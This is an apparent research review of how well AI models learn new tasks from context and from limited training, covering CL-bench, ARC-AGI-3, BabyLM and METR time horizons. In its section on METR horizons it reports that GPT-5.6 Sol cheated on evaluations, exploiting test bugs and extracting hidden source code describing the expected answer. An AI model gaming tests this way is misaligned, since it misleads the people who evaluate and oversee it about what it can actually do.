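| Unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar" | The model has no familiar label to fall back on and does badly | Small models did badly, and large ones much better |

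The models Min and colleagues tested could already tell a good review from a bad one, so they needed the examples mainly to see the format and the choice of labels. Cotra made the same point about GPT-3 and French. The larger models in the other experiment learned a rule that contradicted their training, which is harder to explain as selection. But the rule was only to swap two words, which is no harder to state than the rules of GPT-3's word puzzles.

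Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels. Karpathy had a similar problem with coding models that kept suggesting the standard tool.

### How varied the training tasks must be

The experiments with numbers allow more control because researchers can count the tasks in the training data. *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of w's in training. With few w's, the transformer behaved like a selector and did badly on any new w. Once the number passed a threshold in the tens of thousands, the transformer behaved like a general method for fitting lines and could handle a w it had never seen. So the same kind of network can select or learn, depending on how varied its training was.

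More training does not necessarily make a model a better learner. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the best strategy for the training tasks is always to assume that a prompt comes from one of them. The paper tested a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with stored ones using a fixed measure of similarity. As the amount of data grew, the method, trained on only 16 tasks, first learned the average task, then approximated the general solution, and finally memorised the 16 tasks. Its error on those tasks fell throughout, although memorising them does not help with new ones.

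A language model trains on far more than 16 tasks, which should favour general learning. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text, and they are spread very unevenly across fields. A model might learn generally in programming, where it has seen millions of small problems, while in a field with a few hundred papers it might only select among tasks it learned in training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still describes in-context learning as poorly understood. One of the questions it lists as under study is how far a new task can differ from the training tasks.

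*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky et al., 2023) found that in-context learning could not go far beyond the pretraining data. The study trained transformers on several families of functions, such as straight lines and sine waves. The models were very good at identifying which family a prompt came from, but they did badly on functions that combined a line with a wave, even though they could handle each separately.

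Tong and colleagues suggest that a model could still do a long task absent from its training if a plan breaks the task into familiar steps and the model selects the right skill for each. A model that only selects among skills it already has could do a lot of research this way, since many experiments are new arrangements of routine work. But it would need someone to provide the plan, or enough experience of planning to produce one itself, and it would fail if one of the steps were new.

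In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter tested full-sized language models on formally defined problems, varying the number of examples, their distribution and the wording of the prompt. He argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, and he found that it works. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, and their accuracy differed widely between formally similar problems. A model that had learned the underlying rule should depend less on how a problem is presented.

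### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In-context learning may be more limited than human learning but still better than fine-tuning, the usual alternative. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), a later paper by Lampinen and other colleagues, compares the two. The researchers made up facts with nonsense words so the model could not already know them. They either placed the facts in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, then asked questions that required a small inference.

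A model might read that daxes are heavier than wugs, then be asked whether wugs are lighter than daxes. Models fine-tuned on such facts often failed these reversals, even when they could repeat the original sentence. They generally did better with the same facts in the prompt, both on reversals and on questions that required combining two facts. But fine-tuning could teach a reversal when it was part of a larger body of connected knowledge.

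The researchers then had a model generate inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these to the fine-tuning data, which improved the fine-tuned model's inferences. This is a version of the method described earlier, in which a model generates its own exercises. It works because the model makes better inferences from a text when it is in the prompt than when it is in the training data.

This gives some support to the idea behind Cotra's 2020 argument, that gradient descent could produce a learner better than itself. That learner seems to have come from ordinary training, without the long episodes she thought developers would need. But it was better only at small inferences from short texts, which is far from what an employee learns in six months.

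### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang, one of the two rare languages that Google used to test Hope, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. One person studied the same materials for comparison. The scores below use chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

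| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who studied the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold all the material in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person. Many people took this as proof that a model could learn a language from a book.

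In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the book's translated example sentences separately from its explanations of grammar. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on those sentences did about as well as a language model with the whole book in its context.

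So the models seem to have relied largely on the book's translated examples. This is still learning, since they knew no Kalamang words from training, but it is closer to matching patterns than to applying a rule such as where the verb goes. The book's grammatical explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, so the models could make some use of them. Also, the translations were scored on shared letters, which may give little credit for grammar. It is unclear how much the human translator relied on the explanations.

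### An obscure programming language

Programming languages are a stricter test because a program either produces the right output or doesn't. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses five languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles and that almost nobody uses for real software. Frontier models that solved 85–95% of standard programming problems solved 0–11% of comparable problems in these languages, and none above the easiest level. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help.

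Models have presumably read descriptions of these languages in training, so they lack practice more than information. This fits Patel's view that models need a lot of practice for each skill. But the languages are a poor test of how well a model learns a sensible new language, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Befunge programs run up, down and sideways across a grid. A model that receives text in chunks may find such programs hard to write for the same reason that GPT-3 could not reverse words.

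A fairer test would use a language that is new but not deliberately difficult, with documentation that explains it properly. CL-bench, a much broader test of learning from documents, includes some tasks like this.

### What CL-bench contains

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench, a benchmark with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. A context is one or more documents containing information unlikely to be in a model's training data. Experts created each context by inventing material, altering real material or choosing something recent or obscure. They spent an average of 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest has about 65,000.

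The tasks fall into four groups:

- **Specialist knowledge.** A model might have to decide a case under the laws of an invented country.
- **Rule systems.** These include new games, mathematical systems and programming languages.
- **Procedures.** A model might use a product manual to diagnose a fault.
- **Discovery and simulation.** The model has to find a pattern or law in data, or reason about how a simulated environment will behave.

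To check that the material was new, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, their best model, on 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed. It solved 0.9%. The answers therefore depended on something in the documents, though not necessarily on a skill the model lacked. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new but the model relies on reasoning ability it already has. Most of the tasks are about as novel as playing a party game from its written rules.

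Ten models each attempted every task in the full test three times. On average, they solved 17.2% of all tasks and 11.8% of those in the discovery group.

| Model | All tasks (%) | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
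| o3 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Other teams got similar results. GPT-5.1 scored 21.1% in *From Context to Skills* (2026) and 22.6% in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Zhong and colleagues raised the second score to 28.1% in July 2026 by adding checking steps, and called this the best result so far. All ten models in the table date from 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1, and it often lost track of long contexts and broke rules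 stated explicitly in them.

### What a score of 24% means

It would be easy to conclude that the best model learns only about a quarter of what it reads. But CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every one of its requirements, or rubrics. There are 31,607 rubrics in total, or 16.6 per task on average. If a model meets each rubric with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a task with n rubrics with probability

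pⁿ.

With p = 0.92 and n = 16.6, this is about 0.25, so a model could satisfy 92% of the requirements and still score about as low as GPT-5.1 did. If it satisfied 97%, its score would rise to about 60%. The score can therefore understate how reliably a model learns and exaggerate small improvements in that reliability.

GPT-5.1 did worse overall than this example suggests. Zhong and colleagues found that it met 76% of the rubrics and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved only about 1% of tasks with an average number of rubrics. Its failures must therefore be clustered, with some answers meeting every rubric and others missing many.

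Zhong and colleagues' own figures suggest that most failures on CL-bench were not near misses, contrary to their description. GPT-5.1 met 71.9% of the rubrics in the average task. Since it met all of them in the 22.6% of tasks it solved, it must have met about 64% in the average failed task. Only 281 tasks failed because of a single rubric. If CL-bench allowed one mistake per task, GPT-5.1 would score about 37%, much better but still low.

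A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, shows a similar pattern. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextGuard* that 48% of its failed answers missed three rubrics or fewer. Some of these answers were presumably close to correct, but missing three is a lot in a task with only six rubrics.

The all-or-nothing rule therefore makes the models look worse than they are, but it accounts for only part of their failures. GPT-5.1 learned much more than a quarter of what the tasks required, but it often made several mistakes in one answer.

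Dou and colleagues did not test any people, so it is also hard to say how far the models fall short of a person. They explain that the experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and that other people may lack the background to understand the questions. Someone reading a manual for the first time might miss one of 16 requirements too.

The grading is also imperfect. GPT-5.1 graded every answer, including its own. Two other models agreed with it more than 90% of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 of its judgements found over 90% correct. But even an error rate of a few per cent matters when fewer than a quarter of the answers pass.

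### Whether the failures are failures of learning

In one task, a model must write instructions for a drone carrying dangerous goods, using the manual of an invented delivery company. The user asks for a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the manual contained no such command and refused to use it. But its alternative omitted a required airspace request and didn't specify which drone to send or where. It met two of four rubrics and failed the task.

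That is a serious mistake, and a new employee who made it would need more training. Other failures are weaker evidence about learning. GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it did not justify the direction it assumed for the field or give the units of the positions. Models often made mistakes of form like these. Dou and colleagues found format errors in 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers. The model had ignored part of the context in 55% of them and misused the context in 62%. The figures overlap because one answer can contain several kinds of error.

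Zhong and colleagues classified every rubric by whether it concerned the content of the answer or a local rule about its form or procedure. They classed 55% as local rules and 23% as content, with the rest unclear. In one of their examples, a manual requires a log to include a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but omits the warning has broken a local rule, even though it found the relevant content.

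They conclude that local rules are a key bottleneck, but GPT-5.1 did no worse on them than on the other rubrics. Combining the pass rates they report for eight kinds of local rule gives about 77%, compared with 76% for all the rubrics. Most of its mistakes involved local rules mainly because most of the rubrics tested them.

Their follow-up experiment is more informative. It added three steps to the usual process:

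1. The model first reads the context and lists the rules that its answer must follow.
2. It writes a draft with this list in view.
3. It checks the draft against each rule on the list.
4. It repairs any violations.

When told to list the local rules, the model found 94% of those in the rubrics, which it could not see. But its finished answers followed only about 82% of them, up from 77% without a list. Lists from other tasks gave worse results than no list, so the improvement did not come merely from spending more time on the problem. Twelve other methods, many of which help a model search its context, raised the score by less than a point or lowered it.

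The model could evidently find most of the relevant information but did not apply it reliably. Better search or a longer context window would not fix this. Written notes have much the same weakness.

Models can still do better by preparing before they attempt the tasks. In *From Context to Skills*, a model first used repeated self-play to turn a context into written skills. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%, above Gemini 3 Pro's score without such skills. Repeated attempts help less. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tests the same ability on everyday material, such as four months of bank statements in which the model must find the largest recurring waste of money. More attempts increased the share of tasks that models solved at least once, but the gains slowed after about eight attempts.

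### Finding a law in data

The low scores for discovery seem the most relevant to research, because scientists have to find rules that nobody has written down. The models' success rate was about 6 percentage points lower on discovery tasks than on the others. Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at finding a law than at applying one.

Part of the gap may instead come from context length. Contexts in the discovery group average 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the other groups, and every model does worse on long contexts. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5–10% of those over 32,000.

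Scores also vary more within the groups than between them. Among the tasks that supply explicit rules, all ten models solved over 29% of those on laws and regulations, but most solved less than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. In the discovery group, GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks based on experimental data, above its average for the whole benchmark, but only 17% of those based on observational data. Most models solved less than 11% of the group's tasks about simulated environments.

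So models can sometimes find a pattern in data, especially when an experiment has isolated it, but the pattern is not always a new law. The electron in GPT-5.2's task moved in a spiral, as textbook physics predicts, and the model only had to work out one unknown angle from the measurements. The test also leaves out much of what makes discovery difficult, because someone else has already decided what to measure and collected the data, whereas a player in an unfamiliar game has to do both.

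## Learning unfamiliar games, and learning language from a child's worth of words

In 2022 Cotra named two results that she would count as evidence that AI can learn about as efficiently as people. The first was a model that trains on a number of video games, then learns to play a new one decently from a few hours of experience. The second was a model that performs well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person sees in a lifetime.

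The game test measures how fast a model learns unfamiliar games, with no limit on its earlier training. A model that passed would show that meta-learning can produce an efficient learner. Cotra had estimated that doing this for video games would cost about $200 million. In the language test, the model starts with no earlier training, so the test measures the efficiency of gradient descent itself.

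### Why EfficientZero did not count

EfficientZero learned each Atari game from about two hours of play, so some people thought it had already matched human efficiency. Cotra disagreed because EfficientZero used gradient descent to learn how a game behaves (for example, that the paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal), but chose its moves by searching through possible futures in that learned model.

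EfficientZero took two hours to work out what was going on in the game. Cotra guessed that a person would take 15 to 60 seconds. By her figures, EfficientZero needed 120 to 480 times as much experience. People start with an advantage because they already know what paddles and enemies are, but a transformative model would still have to compete with them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark that comes close to Cotra's game test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

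The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so ARC Prize does not penalise a model for reasoning at length between moves.

At launch, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, as the news site The Decoder explained in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later decided that this gave too much weight to one lucky run. It switched to the median player and reduced the effect of a single weak level, as it announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The median covers only people who completed the level.

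These are the scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| When (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Because the scoring squares efficiency, a model could score about 30% by finishing every level with 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 30% of the levels and failing the rest. The second pattern seems closer to the truth. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so most of the lost points probably come from levels that a model never understood.

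People can solve all of the games, but any one person might not be able to. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate is plausible, because someone who takes one and a half times as many actions as the median scores only 44% for the level.

### What the harness keeps

A harness is the software that shows a model each new state of the game, passes the model's moves to the game and controls what stays in its prompt. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

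OpenAI had investigated this difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the low score had come largely from losing earlier reasoning and messages.

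ARC Prize tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of its benefit therefore probably comes from how it preserves the history of the game. In the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in the notes, which it could read on later turns.

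The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. The technology news site TNW warned in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared scores from the two different setups, Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%.

Even in the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. Better notes may partly explain this, since ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record objects, coordinates and unfinished plans, as in "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

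With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions. It had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, who attempted a game roughly every ten minutes. Astra therefore learned these games from no more experience than people needed, though with far more computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at a game.

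*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but a player can also use fewer actions by planning better routes once the rules are clear. So Astra's lead over people may partly reflect better planning.

### People and reasoning models on the same games

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on simple video games, distinguishing working out how to win a game from winning it again. In one game, the player has to push boxes into deadly holes, collect a key and reach a door. The objects had different colours, but the colours gave no clue to what the objects did, and later levels added new rules.

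| Player | Levels solved, averaged over games | Share of all levels solved | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 75% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 65% | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 55% or less | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80% | 55% | 78 |
| DDQN (learns by weight updates) | 47% | 28% | 4,657 |

The step counts are averages of each game's median. The best models needed about as many steps as people, but whether they solved more levels depends on how levels are counted. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could move on, whereas people moved on after 60 seconds regardless. The first column probably leaves out levels that a model never reached, which would inflate the models' scores because later levels are harder. The second counts those levels as failures, although the model never got to try them. A fair figure would be between the two, close to the human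 one.

The conditions differed in other ways too. The models received the exact position of every object as text, along with general hints about how such games work, and could think for as long as they liked. People played under time pressure, watching the game on a screen while lying in a brain scanner.

DDQN, which learned each game by updating its weights, needed over 60 times as many steps as people. A newer version of EfficientZero also needed orders of magnitude more experience than people, counting its practice on simplified levels. These results support Cotra's view that gradient descent learns slowly. They also show how much faster a trained language model can learn in context, though the language models, unlike DDQN and EfficientZero, began with knowledge from an enormous amount of text.

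People were better at using what they had learned. After their first win on a level, they typically needed 32 steps to win it again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when their reasoning included a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

Memory mattered here too. When Botos and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and left only past observations and actions in the prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% of all levels to 18%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from reasoning less and how much from having no earlier reasoning to reread.

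A game with levels to win still gives the player a reason to explore. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) removed most of that incentive in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Players chose which of six potions to brew, then tried to find its recipe. Some recipes contained clues to others. After 144 rounds, a surprise test covered all six potions and two new ones.

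The 175 people gradually explored different potions, each in their own way. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept brewing one potion they had solved or did surprisingly badly. Asking some of the models to reason step by step helped only a little. Nobody had asked the players to learn every recipe, so repeating a success was not necessarily a mistake. But a researcher who only repeats an experiment that works will not discover much. The five models are older than Astra, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment.

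### Whether a model has met the game test

On a plain reading of Cotra's words, GPT-6 Astra has met her game test. It learned games it had not seen before from the equivalent of minutes of human play rather than hours. Her objection to EfficientZero does not apply, because Astra worked out what was going on in about as many actions as a person needs, or fewer.

The rapid rise in scores in 2026 might be partly due to developers training their models on similar games. This would have been easy, because ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and developers can make more in the same style. Memorising the public games would not be enough, since the official scores come from different ones. One entrant in ARC Prize's contest for outside developers found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one person using an older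 open model. Training on similar games cannot explain why Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed only the harness.

Such training would not disqualify Astra anyway, because Cotra's test begins with a model that has trained on other games. Practice on thousands of them would be the kind of meta-learning she had in mind. It would matter more for whether the result generalizes to other work. A model that became a good learner by playing small puzzle games might be much less efficient in a laboratory, where one that became a good learner through general training should do better. Outsiders seldom know enough about a model's training to tell which kind made it a good learner.

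A stricter reading would require a game that takes a person a long time to master. Cotra had in mind complex skills such as a hard video game or a new type of mathematics. ARC Prize describes its games as deterministic and closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games also show the player the new state after every move, though not whether the move was good. A model can therefore test its ideas as it plays, which may be one reason models look so much better here than on CL-bench, where an answer must meet every requirement.

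Some evidence comes from harder games. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is the sequel to a popular one, so Sol may already have known much of the strategy.

### Language from ten million words

BabyLM, an annual research competition, comes closest to Cotra's language test. Its entrants train language models from scratch on a limited number of words. The main English tracks in 2026 have these limits:

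| Track | Words in the training text | Words read in total, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-Small | 10 million | 100 million |
| Strict | 100 million | 1 billion |

Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day reaches 10 million in about 16 months, 100 million in about 14 years, and nearly 600 million in 80 years. Both tracks therefore allow less text than Cotra's test, although a model may train on the same text several times.

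*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed by an automated research system called Qiushi Engine. The model led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026 with a score of 42.25. The best entry from another team scored 41.80.

The score is the average of nine measures. Seven test language ability, and the leader averaged 53.15 on them. The other two measure how closely a model's predictions match human reading times and the order in which children learn words. The leader averaged only 4.10 on these, partly because even a useful improvement in predicting reading times produces a small score. These two results lower the overall average to 42.25, so that figure is not the percentage of English the model has learned.

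The separate tests are more informative. The two Qiushi models and the eight leading entries from other teams scored about 67 to 73 on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would give 50. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, they scored 36 to 41, against 37.5 for guessing. They also did poorly at tracking objects through a series of changes, scoring 17 to 29 on a test similar to reading that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box and then answering where the key is. These models have learned a fair amount of grammar but are much worse at using information from a passage.

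Yang and colleagues say the overall score cannot be compared directly with large models' scores on other tests, but the difference in training data is easier to measure. A model trained on a trillion words has used 10,000 times as much text as Strict-Small allows. Even GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, used about 2,000 times as much. The competition also allows some help from other models, so the word limit may understate what went into an entry.

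The leading Strict-Small models do not meet Cotra's language test, since they do little better than chance at some basic tasks. They trained on less than a fiftieth of the words in a lifetime, so their failure doesn't show that a lifetime of words would be too few. But their results give no sign that gradient descent has become anywhere near as efficient as a child.

If a model can learn in context as Astra does, its developer may not need gradient descent to be efficient for the model to pick up new work quickly. That efficiency would matter more if the model had to store months of experience in its weights. Neither of Cotra's tests covers that kind of learning. A model could pass both and still be unable to keep improving at a job for half a year, retain what it learned after its context was cleared, or recognise which of its unsolved problems was worth working on.

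## Whether long-horizon training is needed

An employee can get better at a job through half a year of practice. If a model needed training tasks that long, Cotra's highest estimates from 2020 could still be right. Kokotajlo thought a developer could train a model mostly on short tasks and then add relatively few long ones.

### A small number of long tasks

Kokotajlo gave rough figures for this in *AI Timelines*. He claimed that a model already trained on 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment would probably need only 100 million more, or fewer, if each was a task lasting a million seconds. A million seconds is about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

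If each short data point lasts one second, the two parts contain the same amount of experience:

short part: 10¹⁴ × 1 second = 10¹⁴ seconds

long part: 10⁸ × 10⁶ seconds = 10¹⁴ seconds.

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to total experience, so adding the long tasks doubles the compute. The table shows how training compute changes with the number of long tasks.

| Million-second tasks | Experience they contain (seconds) | Cost relative to short training alone |
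|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 100 million (Kokotajlo) | 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| 10 billion | 10¹⁶ | About 100 |
| 1 trillion | 10¹⁸ | About 10,000 |
| 100 trillion, replacing the short data points | 10²⁰ | 1,000,000 |

The last row uses as many long data points as short ones, as Cotra's formula does. Kokotajlo assumed a millionth as many long ones, perhaps because short training already teaches most of what a long task requires. He offered no measurements, but even if training needed 100 times as many long data points as he assumed, it would still take only a ten-thousandth of the compute that training on long tasks alone would.

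Cotra replied that she now agreed with him about mixing a lot of short training with a little long training.

### How task lengths have grown

METR's time horizons are the main evidence on how models cope with longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours late that year, and Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026.

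The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Only 19 of METR's software tasks were thought to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had often guessed these times instead of measuring them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks were still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

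Cheating was another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

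Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models' vision is poor. A model that can complete a day-long programming task therefore can't necessarily complete day-long tasks of other kinds.

### What this growth implies about training

Developers seldom publish how long their reinforcement-learning tasks are, so it is hard to interpret the growth in the length of tasks models can complete. If a model trained only on tasks of under an hour can do a day's work, its ability must have carried over from short tasks to long ones. But if its developer lengthened the training tasks every year, the same growth would be compatible with models needing practice at every new length.

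The cost of long attempts gives some idea of how many a developer can afford. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR believe this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which is about the length of Kokotajlo's long tasks.

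At $251 each, his 100 million attempts would cost about $25 billion. A developer would pay less than the customer price to run its own model, but would also have to pay for the weight updates. Cotra's formula required 65 billion attempts even for her small video-game learner, and that many would cost about $16 trillion at gotree's price. No developer has spent anything like that, so Opus 4.7 must have learned to do this work with far less practice on projects the size of gotree.

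Cotra's formula could still be right, because it uses the effective horizon rather than the length of the task. Someone who recreates a program can check its output against the correct output every few minutes, so the effective horizon may be short even if the project takes months. The gotree result is therefore strong evidence that a long task need not require long-horizon training, but weak evidence about tasks where mistakes take months to appear.

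Long attempts also take calendar time. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks kept a model working for 19 days and cost $2,600. A developer can run thousands of such attempts at once, but it can't learn from their final results until they finish. A three-month training run could fit fewer than five successive rounds of 19-day attempts, or about 150 rounds of 14-hour attempts.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that in software engineering (SWE), developers generally can't afford reinforcement learning in which each attempt uses as many resources as the model will use after release. But it suggests that skill from smaller tasks may carry over fairly easily.

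A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent has a probability q of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It then completes t hours with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so its 50% horizon is

h = ln 2 / −ln(1 − q).

If q is 5%, the horizon is about 13.5 hours. If the agent learns to notice and repair nine in ten of these mistakes, q falls to 0.5% and the horizon rises to about 138 hours. A model can practise finding and repairing mistakes on short tasks, so its horizon could grow tenfold without training on longer tasks. Redwood Research expects each doubling to become easier as agents get better at recovering, because an agent that repairs every mistake can keep going indefinitely.

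### Very large software projects

Redwood Research estimated that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. The essay's author had expected a ratio of about four, but now considered one well above 100 plausible. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seemed two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

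Applying these ratios to Opus 4.6's twelve hours gives about six working weeks for easily checked software and four to six hours for ordinary work inside an AI company. Both the ratios and the twelve-hour figure are rough, but the gap between the two kinds of work is large enough to matter.

The author also gave AI agents two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of initial guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem where people had already found most of the easy improvements, the agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

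The essay attributes the difference mainly to what an agent can check for itself. When a project is easy to check, the agent writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. A bad decision does little harm if a test exposes it the next day.

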